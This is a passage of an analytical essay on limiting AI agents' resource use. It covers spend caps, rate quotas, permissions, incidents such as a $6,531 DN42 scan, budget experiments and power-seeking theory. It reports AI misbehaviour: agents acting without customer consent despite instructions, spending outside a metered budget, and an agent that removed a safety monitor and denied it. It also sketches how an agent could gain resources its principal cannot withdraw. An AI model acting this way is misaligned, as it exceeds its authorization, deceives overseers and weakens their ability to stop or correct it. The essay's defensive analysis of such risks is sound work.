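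An early version accepted negative amounts. A parent agent with 50,000 tokens could give a child −20,000, which would raise the parent's own balance to 70,000. The two balances would still add up to 50,000, so a check on the sum alone would not reveal the problem, but the parent could spend all 70,000. By repeating the split, it could increase its allowance without limit. Version 0.0.4 fixed this by requiring every amount to be finite and non-negative. It also fixed a bug that let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out.

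### Splitting a rate and splitting a stock

The unused part of a renewable allowance is lost when the allowance resets. Suppose an organisation may use 40,000 input tokens a minute and gives each of two teams 20,000. Whenever one team is idle, 20,000 tokens are wasted each minute, even if the other team needs them. A strict split of a fixed budget doesn't have this problem, because what one team leaves unused remains available to the other.

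Anthropic lets the limits for separate workspaces add up to more than the organisation's limit, which still applies. For example, two teams in an organisation limited to 40,000 tokens a minute could each have a limit of 30,000. Either team can then use up to 30,000 when the other is quiet. If both are busy, one may get only 10,000, but it can catch up later. Overlapping limits are riskier for a fixed stock. If two agents share a $40,000 grant and each may spend $30,000, the first can leave the second with $10,000 for the rest of the project.

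Overlapping limits work only if a single counter covers everyone. Microsoft's *Advanced request throttling with Azure API Management* warns that each regional gateway, which forwards requests and enforces limits, keeps its own count for rate limits. A company with gateways in three regions could therefore use 300,000 tokens a minute under a limit of 100,000. Counters can also miss some use. At Anthropic, a spend limit on an organisation's default workspace might not count sessions of Managed Agents, the company's service for running agents. Operators should rely on the organisation's own limit, which does count them.

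### When a monthly cap makes money look renewable

Every spend cap in the table resets each month. That suits a department with a monthly income, because it matches spending to the money coming in. But a fixed grant doesn't refill when the cap resets. With a $1,200 grant and a cap of $500 a month, an agent can spend $500 in each of the first two months and the last $200 in the third. It stays within the cap but uses up the grant long before the end of a year-long project.

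A lower cap of $100 a month would make the grant last twelve months, but it would also stop the agent from spending $300 in the month when the money would do the most good. A limit on the total is usually better, perhaps with a monthly limit to catch runaway loops. An operator could get close to this by prepaying for $1,200 of credit and leaving automatic top-ups off. Azure's yearly token quota could cover the same period, but as Microsoft points out, a token count doesn't convert to a stable dollar amount, because prices differ between models.

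The monthly reset also lets an agent spend its full $500 on January 31 and another $500 on February 1. A token bucket that refilled gradually would prevent this, but the agent could still eventually spend the whole grant.

### What a limit in dollars leaves out

A spend cap treats $50 of processor time on a spare machine the same as a $50 payment that nobody can reverse. AWS does have a separate rule for internet domain names, which lets customers with a spend limit buy only one every 24 hours. That would limit the damage from an agent that kept registering the wrong names, but the rule applies only to domains, and somebody had to write it specifically for them.

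Spending limits hardly affect deletion, so the usual safeguard is a permission, which determines whether an agent can take an action at all. Under Ye and Tan's contracts, for example, an agent assigned to analyse data can't make payments, even if it has plenty left in its budget.

*Concordat* makes permissions depend on what has already happened. A customer-service agent might be allowed to look up a booking at any time but to cancel it only after the customer has agreed. The library offers the model only the tools it may use at that point, and some decisions require a person's approval. Sikaroudi tested this on simulated airline customers who at first refused to confirm a change and told the agent to get on with it. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a standard agent made changes without an explicit "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, although its instructions forbade this, while the *Concordat* agent made none.

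That zero follows from the design, since the same check for the word "yes" unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The standard agent's rate of violations is more informative. A budget would hardly have helped, because each unauthorised change takes only one tool call. The restriction didn't clearly make the agent less useful. The restricted agent completed 105 runs successfully, compared with 112 for the standard agent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

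Unlike budgets, permissions don't limit quantity. An agent that needs to delete old files every day must have permission to delete, and it can then delete too many. An operator could combine the permission with a token bucket that refills slowly. This would limit the rate of deletion, although refilling the bucket wouldn't restore any deleted files. If the bucket holds five deletions and refills at five a day, a faulty agent can destroy at most ten files in the first 24 hours, which gives somebody time to notice.

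## How agents behave under budgets

The two looping agents that cost their team $47,000 had no spending limit. Two cases from 2026 show that other kinds of agent can lose money just as easily, though different limits would have prevented those losses.

### A network scan that cost $6,531

In May 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) gives a first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent's operator had told it to index the network and given it an AWS key that would expire the following week.

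InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services. The agent then reapplied its setup template several times, which duplicated the whole system. A day later, the operator found a charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. Commenters estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

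The agent's original plan could not have worked at any price. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), it proposed to scan an entire block of 2^120 internet addresses every hour at 100 gigabits a second. Sending a single bit to each address at that speed would take about 400 quadrillion years.

The exact figures make the evidence for this case look stronger than it is. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, notes that the evidence comes from Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, which outsiders can't check. The figure for the bill comes from an email that also asked DN42's members for donations.

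The operator had set no limit on the number or size of machines, or on total spending. A rate quota would not have stopped the loss, because machines keep costing money after the agent has rented them. Suppose each copy of the system costs $20 an hour and the agent may create only one copy an hour. After a day it has paid for 24 hours of the oldest copy, 23 of the next and so on, for a total of 300 hours and $6,000. After two days the total is $23,520. An allocation quota of one copy would hold the cost to $480 a day, but only a limit on total spending would stop the charges.

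A spending alert would have come too late, because AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. InfoQ points out that AWS's activity log records a new machine within minutes, so an operator can set an alert for the launch instead of the cost. An account rule against large machines would have blocked the launches.

### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

An accounting agent at a financial company lost money much faster. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec (2026) covered it for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent's job was to resolve discrepancies in the company's ledger, and it could change the billing databases directly. It came across a corrupted value, and its tool for formatting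 the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted real transactions.

Each call cost about $3.33. A rate quota of ten calls a minute would have limited the cost to $2,000 an hour. That would have prevented most of the loss if somebody had noticed within the hour, but an unattended loop would still have cost $50,000 after 25 hours. A $500 spend cap would have ended the loop after 150 calls, or about 36 seconds, if it had taken effect immediately.

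Spend caps often take effect late, and the table shows how much a ten-minute delay would have cost in each case.

| Case | Loss | Average per hour | Cost of a ten-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two looping research agents | $47,000 in 11 days | $178 | $30 |
| DN42 scan | $6,531 in a day | $272 | $45 |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 in an hour | $50,000 | $8,300 |

If the accounting agent had also been limited to ten calls a minute, the delay would have cost only $333. A rate quota can therefore limit how far an agent overshoots a spend cap that is slow to take effect.

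Churchill recommends checking both limits before every paid call and having the agent stop and ask a person when a tool fails. Neither limit would have protected the ledger, since even one wrong correction can disrupt a transaction. To prevent this, Churchill would let the agent propose corrections but not apply them.

### A wallet that refills itself

A prepaid balance limits the loss only if nothing replaces the money. Suppose an agent's wallet holds $100 and automatically refills with $80 from its owner's bank account whenever the balance falls to $20. An agent stuck in a loop can then keep spending, even though the owner's savings are as depletable as any grant.

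A rate quota of one refill a day would slow the loss to $80 a day, or $2,400 over 30 days. A cap of three refills in total would limit the loss to $340, including the original $100. The owner therefore has to limit the money that enters the wallet.

### Coding with and without a budget

Experiments on budgets have mostly tested whether agents can do the same work with fewer resources. Ye and Tan tested this on 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote the code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The researchers ran each problem twice, using models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, which are now old.

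In the budgeted version, the agents could use up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. They also received instructions about the budget and regular updates on how much they had used. In the other version, they had no token limit or budget information and could use six rounds.

| Average per problem | No budget | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Calls to the model | 9.0 | 4.5 |
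| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The budgeted agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved 37 problems instead of 42. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the test was too small to rule out a real drop in success. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 percentage points worse to 2 points better.

Ye and Tan changed several controls at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them saved the tokens. The token limit didn't, because no budgeted run reached 50,000 tokens. The average and variance they report imply that no single run used more than about 30,000. The saving must have come from some combination of fewer rounds, a limit on model calls, and the instructions and updates.

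Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what else the principal could use the tokens for. Without a budget, the agents used about 2.2 million more tokens and solved five more problems. Each extra solution therefore took 436,000 tokens, or 44 cents at $1 per million tokens. A principal with spare capacity should probably pay that, but one who needs the last few million tokens for a more important job might not.

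Ye and Tan also tested 24 urgent communication tasks, where a quality target and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23% without a significant change in quality. One agent without these limits got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted an answer.

In another of their tests, agents solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, and 86% with a 90-second limit and moderate reasoning. The time limit seems to explain most of the difference, because 26% of runs timed out under the shorter limit and 10% under the longer one. If those timeouts counted as failures, agents solved about 95% of the puzzles they finished in both settings.

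### Whether agents know what a job will cost

An agent can plan around a budget only if it can estimate how much more the job will need. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can estimate this for their own computation and for the costs their actions incur in their environment. The distinction matters because an agent can save tokens by thinking less and still sign an expensive contract.

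Researchers had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempt each task without a budget. They then replayed each run and, at every step, asked the same model to estimate a range for its remaining resource use or declare success impossible. For box-pushing puzzles, search questions and software repairs, the models estimated their own token use. In a simulated warehouse, they estimated the money, time and storage that 24 weeks of decisions would require.

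In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated their needs more often than they overestimated them. Weaker models were more optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth.

Models that were better at a task weren't always better at estimating its cost. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 75.8% of the time, but its estimated ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, at 71.1%, but its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time. The highest rate for any model on any task was 50.2%.

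An operator can sometimes forecast costs just as well without asking the agent. Lin and colleagues compared the warehouse estimates with a simple forecast that assumes each remaining turn will use as much as the average turn so far. If an agent has spent $4,000 in four of 12 turns, the forecast is that it will spend another $8,000. The models' estimates were usually better than this forecast for storage, but often they were no better for money.

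An overoptimistic agent is likely to do more damage when its budget is depletable. Suppose an agent has $100 left and starts a job that it expects to cost $80 but that costs $130. If the $100 is a monthly allowance, the agent can probably finish next month. If it is the last of a grant, the principal may have neither the money nor a finished job. Lin and colleagues didn't test this difference.

One experiment stopped each run as soon as the model declared success impossible. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose an operator has 100 jobs, half of which would fail after spending $10 each. With the largest saving and the largest drop in success, stopping early would save $320 and lose an average of 4.2 finished jobs, so it is worthwhile if a finished job is worth less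 than about $76. On idle machines that the principal already owns, stopping early saves almost nothing and mainly loses finished work.

### Telling agents what remains

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* tested whether agents work better when they can see their remaining budget. Each agent had separate limits on web searches and page visits for every question. After every tool result, some agents saw how much of each limit remained and advice on using it. Across three models and three sets of questions, this information raised accuracy every time, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

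The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions that require web research. The last column, which the experiment did not measure, uses these averages to estimate how many questions the agent would answer correctly if it had to share 10,000 searches among all 1,266.

| Balance shown? | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches per question | Cost per question | Correct answers from 10,000 searches |
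|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2¢ | 130 |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 8.0¢ | 76 |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9¢ | 88 |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8¢ | 151 |

An agent that could see its balance did about as well with a limit of 10 as the ordinary agent did with 100, at a 31% lower cost. But when both had a limit of 10, the agent that saw its balance spent 31% more. It searched slightly more often and visited almost twice as many pages. Showing an agent its balance can therefore improve its work without reducing its spending.

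Using more of the budget made sense in this experiment because each question came with a new budget, and unused searches were worthless once the question was over. The prompt also encouraged the agents to make the best use of what they had. A more elaborate agent in the same study answered 24.6% of the questions correctly when it used leftover budget for new attempts, and 18.7% when it stopped at its first verified answer.

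A fixed stock of searches would change which limit is best. Among agents that couldn't see their balance, the one with a limit of 100 was the most accurate. But with only 10,000 searches in total, it would run out after about 702 questions and get 88 right, while the agent with a limit of 10 would reach the last question and get 130 right. The agent that saw its balance would run out 87 questions early but still get 151 right, so using more searches per question can be worthwhile even when the stock is fixed.

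### Asking an agent to stop, or stopping it

Ye and Tan distinguish between soft and hard enforcement. In soft enforcement, the operator tells the agent its budget and relies on the agent to stay within it. In hard enforcement, software outside the agent counts what the agent uses and stops it at the limit, whatever the agent does.

Relying on an agent to keep to its budget is a weak safeguard on its own. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which language models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight. The BAGEN results suggest that an agent trying to follow its instructions can also overrun its budget if it underestimates how much a job will use. A budget notice also has no effect on somebody who steals the agent's credentials. InfoQ reports that thieves ran up $14,000 in charges in a day on the AWS account of a three-person company that normally paid $10 to $15 a month.

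In *RSIGym*, every paid service checks the agent's balance before it accepts a request. Six agents each had $2,500 to spend over five runs, and they used between 6.5% and 83.3% of it. A hard limit therefore sets the maximum loss but is a poor guide to how much an agent will spend below it, or how well. When the researchers doubled the budget from $500 to $1,000 a run, performance improved in three of four comparisons, though only slightly in two of them. In the fourth, the agent spent $869 instead of $440 and did worse.

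An external limit also covers only the spending it measures. In one run, an agent made a few model calls outside the metered budget, and the researchers stopped the run.

External limits also have a practical drawback, because they can stop an agent just before it finishes. If a cap stops an agent that needs another $20 to save its results, the principal may lose everything it has already paid for. An agent that can see its balance has a chance to save its work before it reaches the cap. Operators can enforce the limit from outside and also tell the agent how much remains.

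None of these experiments directly compared soft and hard enforcement. Ye and Tan's budgeted coding agents had both, and all the web-search agents had hard limits whether or not they could see their balance. The case for hard enforcement is based more on how it works than on measured results. It seems strongest for depletable resources, since no reset will replace what an overrun uses up.

### How to test depletability itself

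None of these studies varied whether the resource was depletable. Each coding problem and search question came with a new budget, so the agent couldn't carry savings over to later work. The warehouse simulation counted money, time and storage as totals over 24 weeks, even though storage space becomes available again when goods leave. The shared-energy experiment varied how fast the reserve regrew but never compared it with a reserve that didn't regrow.

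A direct test could adapt the earlier two-year example to two rounds of research, without the discounting. After an agent has used *q* searches in a round, the next one adds 10 − *q* points. One group of agents gets ten searches to divide between the rounds, and the other gets five in each round, with no carryover. The best plan for both groups is five searches per round, so searches are equally scarce and only depletability differs.

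Before the first round, the researchers would then tell half of each group that the second round will be more valuable, with another search adding 14 − *q* points. This changes the best plan only for agents with the fixed stock.

| Supply | Second round | Best use in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 searches for both rounds together | Same value | 5 |
| 10 searches for both rounds together | More valuable | 3 |
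| 5 searches in each round | Same value | 5 |
| 5 searches in each round | More valuable | 5 |

If the number of searches typically varies by about two from run to run, fewer than 20 runs per condition would probably be enough to detect a drop from five to three. The researchers could repeat the test with a surcharge or a hard cap on first-round use to see whether either brings agents closer to the best plan.

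Another version could test whether the risk of mistaken instructions justifies saving more. In some runs, the researchers would announce after the first round that the first-round task was a mistake and earned no points. If this happens one time in ten, the best first-round use of the fixed stock falls only from 5 to 4.74, and detecting that difference would take about 900 runs per condition. If it happens half the time, the best use falls to 3.33, and about 25 runs would be enough.

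Telling agents whether a resource renews might be enough for routine work if agents with a fixed stock saved more for a valuable second round without any surcharge or cap. If they used about five searches in every condition, the operator would have to set different limits for depletable and renewable resources.

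## Acquiring a lasting supply versus spending a stock

These experiments and limits all concern waste. An operator may also limit resources to keep an agent from gaining power, meaning the ability to act without approval and to keep going after someone tries to stop it. A lighter rule for renewable resources helps prevent waste but can defeat a limit on power, because a one-time grant eventually runs out, whereas a revenue stream, a standing allocation of processors or a source of electricity keeps supplying the agent.

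### $10,000 once or $1,000 a month

Suppose an agent could receive either a single grant of $10,000 or $1,000 a month forever. The monthly payments equal the grant after ten months and total $36,000 after three years. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the endless series of payments is worth about $125,000 today.

An operator who worries about waste should guard the grant more closely, since nothing replaces what the agent wastes. If the worry is the agent's power, the stream needs closer guarding, because an agent that lives on it may never need to ask the principal for more. The less the agent costs to run, the more independent the stream can make it.

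| Running cost per month | $10,000 grant | $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | Lasts 20 months | Lasts indefinitely, with $500 a month to spare |
| $1,000 | Lasts 10 months | Lasts indefinitely, with nothing to spare |
| $2,000 | Lasts 5 months | Covers half the cost indefinitely |

When a grant runs out, the agent has to return to its principal for more, and the principal can then ask what it has been doing. An agent with a stream of income can avoid returning only if the stream covers its running costs, so whether it covers them matters more here than the size of any one payment.

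An agent whose job ends in six months would do better with the grant, since the stream pays only $6,000 by then. But the stream continues after the job ends, and another agent or a thief with the same credentials could use it.

### When a surcharge encourages acquisition

A surcharge on depletable resources can push an agent towards acquiring a lasting supply. Suppose an agent needs 200 processor-hours. It can spend $200 in grant credits, which the operator counts as $300 because they won't be replenished. Or it can open an account with a provider that gives away 200 hours every month, but this causes a delay that does $250 of harm. Without the surcharge, the agent spends the credits. With the surcharge, it opens the account, which over the next year offers 2,400 hours that nobody has approved.

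The operator could avoid this by counting both the account and the hours against the agent's limit, much as attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses.

### Why almost any goal might call for more resources

The worry about acquisition goes back to an argument that applies whatever an agent's goals are. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a chess-playing robot, if capable enough, would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety unless its designers took precautions. More computing power would help it play better chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal.

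*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the argument mathematically. It divides a toy universe into regions where the agent's actions consume and produce resources. If the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but can get more resources out of it than it puts in and use the surplus to advance its goal elsewhere, then no optimal plan leaves that region alone.

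For example, an agent might use two units of a resource to take over a region that yields five units once, for a net gain of three. If the region instead yields one unit per step indefinitely, the agent's net gain reaches three after five steps and keeps growing. The agent has a reason to take either region, but over a long enough period it gains far more from the lasting supply.

The result depends heavily on the agent's indifference. If taking the region has a downside the agent cares about, such as a penalty larger than the surplus, the agent can do better by leaving the region alone. The model also assumes that the agent finds and follows the best plan. It shows that such an agent would have a reason to take resources, but not whether a particular language model would act on that reason or have the required kind of goal.

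### The power-seeking theorems

Turner's thesis includes more general results, which he and colleagues had published in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a given state roughly as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to move towards states that keep more options open.

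Suppose an agent can either take a grant, which leads to one final outcome, or set up an income, which lets it choose among three others. The four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways. The grant's outcome comes first in six of these rankings, and one of the other three comes first in the remaining 18. An agent that only wants its favourite outcome therefore sets up the income under three-quarters of the possible rankings, even though it never values income for its own sake.

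This matters less the less patient the agent is. Suppose each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the three outcomes that need an income arrive one step later, so the agent multiplies their value by a discount factor *g*. The chance that setting up the income is optimal is 0.75 × *g*, which is 75% for a perfectly patient agent (*g* = 1), 67.5% if *g* is 0.9 and 37.5% if *g* is 0.5.

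The original theorems also assume that the environment is finite, and that the agent observes it fully and behaves optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*. They showed that similar tendencies appear in any decision procedure that people could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, provided that most of the reachable outcomes require power.

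These results count possible goals, and training doesn't pick goals at random. Suppose that nine times out of ten, training gives the agent one of the six rankings that favour the grant. The agent then sets up the income only 10% of the time, although 18 of the 24 rankings favour doing so. Turner himself has since criticised the use of the optimal-policy theorems as evidence about trained models. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to close part of the gap between the theorems and trained models in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*. They assumed that a trained agent has learned some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and proved that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their critics doubt that language models learn a goal in that sense.

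Acquiring resources also does not always increase an agent's options. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) found that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that allow more choices later, but would have no general bias towards acquiring resources. A year's lease on a server, for example, gives the agent a lasting supply but ties up money that it could have used for something else.

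The theorems therefore give an operator a reason for caution, but they are a weak basis for predicting what a particular agent will do. An operator can justify a limit on acquisition without them, because a lasting supply lets an error continue whether or not the agent seeks power. The DN42 agent, for example, apparently duplicated its rented machines by mistake, and they kept running up charges.

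### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public guidelines for model behaviour, bars a model from accumulating "compute, data, credentials, or other resources" as a goal in itself. A model may consider doing so only as a means of carrying out its instructions.

The 2025 guidelines also treat spending differently from acquiring. A model working on its own must keep to an agreed scope, which covers what it may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must ask. The scope can include a maximum cost and must include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new one. The guidelines list acquiring resources and starting sub-agents among high-risk activities, which the model must avoid unless its instructions explicitly authorize them. Any sub-agents must work under the same scope.

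In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. Suppose the agent joins a $30-a-month travel club to get a cheaper room. The first payment fits easily within the budget, but the charges continue after the deadline. A cap on total cost would cover those charges only if it counted future payments. Otherwise, the user has to rely on the rule about acquisition, which sets no threshold at which an ordinary purchase becomes resource acquisition.

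Under another rule, the model should minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones". Its examples include buying tickets, deleting files and even generating tokens, since generating them can use the user's time and money. The model should prefer steps it can easily reverse on its own and should back things up before taking steps it can't. For instance, if asked to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead.

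OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version moves the rule on side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can override explicitly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the move, but he relays an AI model's view that it changes little in practice, given what users could already authorize. He also points to a new note that a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Applied to resource limits, this would stop an agent that may not open an account from having a sub-agent open it.

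OpenAI's revised Model Spec now requires explicit and specific permission for a side effect that burdens the user much more than the request implies, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A new root-level rule requires models to cooperate when authorized people pause, correct, replace or stop them. The report describes no change to the rule on acquiring resources, but it compares the new version only with the one from August 2026, so it doesn't show whether the 2025 wording survives.

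In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and says clear rules make most sense where, among other things, errors would have severe consequences. It ranks human oversight above Claude's other priorities because training might produce harmful values that people would need to find and correct. It also asks Claude not to gain or keep power in unauthorized ways and to take special care before destructive actions. An income that nobody can cut off would make an AI agent harder to correct, so this ranking seems to support a stricter limit on lasting supplies, although that is an inference.

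Neither company appears to set different rules for renewable and depletable resources, so an operator who wants a lighter rule for renewables will have to write one. Both companies care about whether somebody can undo an action and whether people stay in control, and OpenAI's 2025 version also requires explicit permission to acquire resources.

The operator will also have to enforce the limit. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" its guidelines. A week before it updated the guidelines, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

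### Supplies the principal can take back

A good reply to the reversal is that a monthly allowance continues only as long as the principal keeps paying it. If the principal can stop it at any time, the agent has gained very little independence. An agent has more independence if it owns the source of its income or already holds a large sum in its own wallet.

The table shows the most a faulty agent could spend in each case if the principal notices the problem after two months. It assumes the agent can spend money as fast as it arrives.

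| Supply | The principal can withdraw it | The principal can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 once | Up to $10,000, less whatever is left after two months | $10,000 |
| $1,000 a month | $2,000 | No limit |

A stream of funding that the principal can stop exposes less money than a grant paid out all at once. A stream is more dangerous than a grant only when the agent controls its source, so the operator should ask who controls a renewable resource before giving it a lighter limit.

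A right to withdraw an agent's allowance can be hard to use. Suppose the agent also runs the company's nightly backups. Stopping its allowance would stop the backups, so the principal may hesitate while the agent keeps spending. The right is of little use unless the principal has another way to do the essential work.

An agent can also turn an allowance that the principal controls into money or assets that the principal doesn't control. If it moves $400 a month into its own wallet, it has $10,000 after 25 months, and the principal can't get that money back by stopping the allowance. It could do the same by prepaying for a long lease in its own name. The operator therefore has to limit transfers and long commitments as well as the monthly amount, and return unspent money to the principal. Agents can still carry over savings from a fixed grant, as advised earlier, if the principal holds the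 savings and the agent can draw on them only for approved work.

### Supplies that expire

An allowance that expires stops the agent unless somebody renews it, while one that the principal can withdraw relies on somebody noticing a problem and acting. The difference matters when nobody is paying attention, as in the eleven days before anyone discovered the looping agents. OpenAI's shutdown timer works like an expiring allowance, because it ends the agent's authority even if the agent still has money.

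Frequent renewals take up reviewers' time. Suppose an agent receives $1,000 a month, each review costs $60, and there is a 2% chance each month that a fault will start that wastes the whole allowance until the next review. On average, a fault begins halfway between two reviews. The approximate costs are as follows.

| Time between reviews | Review cost per month | Average waste per month | Total |
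|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $60 | $10 | $70 |
| 2 months | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| 3 months | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| 6 months | $10 | $60 | $70 |
| 12 months | $5 | $120 | $125 |

A review every two or three months costs the least, but an operator who also worries about what the agent might do with the money should review it more often. Too many reviews can make each one less useful. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can teach them to approve everything automatically, and a manager who renews 40 agents every Monday may stop reading the requests.

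An expiry date on a fixed stock gives the agent an incentive to spend what is left before the deadline, even on work of little value. The operator can reduce this incentive by letting the agent's authority expire while the money stays with the principal, and by not shrinking the next grant when the agent leaves part of this one unspent. Agents with essential duties, such as running backups, also need a reminder well before the deadline, so that an overlooked renewal form doesn't interrupt their work.

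### Separate tests for consumption and acquisition

An operator can deal with the reversal by applying separate tests to what an agent uses up and what it gains control of. When the agent uses something up, the operator asks whether anyone can restore it and how much money or effort that would take. When the agent gains control of a supply, the operator asks whether it will outlast the job and whether the principal can withdraw it.

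| Action | Can anyone restore what it uses? | Does it leave a lasting supply? | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using idle processors overnight | Nothing much to restore | No | Very light |
| Spending $200 of a fixed grant | Only if the funder tops it up | No | A charge or a cap on the total |
| Receiving $1,000 a month from the principal | Yes, next month | Yes, but the principal can stop it | A monthly ceiling and an expiry date |
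| Leasing a server for a year with grant money | Only through a refund | Yes, and the lease may be hard to cancel | Approval, plus the cap on the grant |
| Sending customers' payments to the agent's own wallet | It uses almost nothing | Yes, and the principal can't stop it | A ban without explicit authorization |

The server lease has to pass both tests. With only the consumption test, a $200 lease would look the same as $200 of ordinary computing. With only the acquisition test, a lease the principal could cancel might look harmless even when it used up the last of the grant. Combining the results into one score would let a good result on one test hide a bad result on the other, so the operator should apply whichever limit is stricter.

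The acquisition test can be less strict for small supplies. A free account that provides ten minutes of processing a month does little for an agent that costs $1,000 a month to run. But small supplies add up, because an agent that can open one account can often open a thousand. Any exemption should therefore limit the total held by the agent and all its sub-agents, as with the daily spending allowance. The operator can set that limit well below the agent's running costs, so that the agent still has to come back to its principal.
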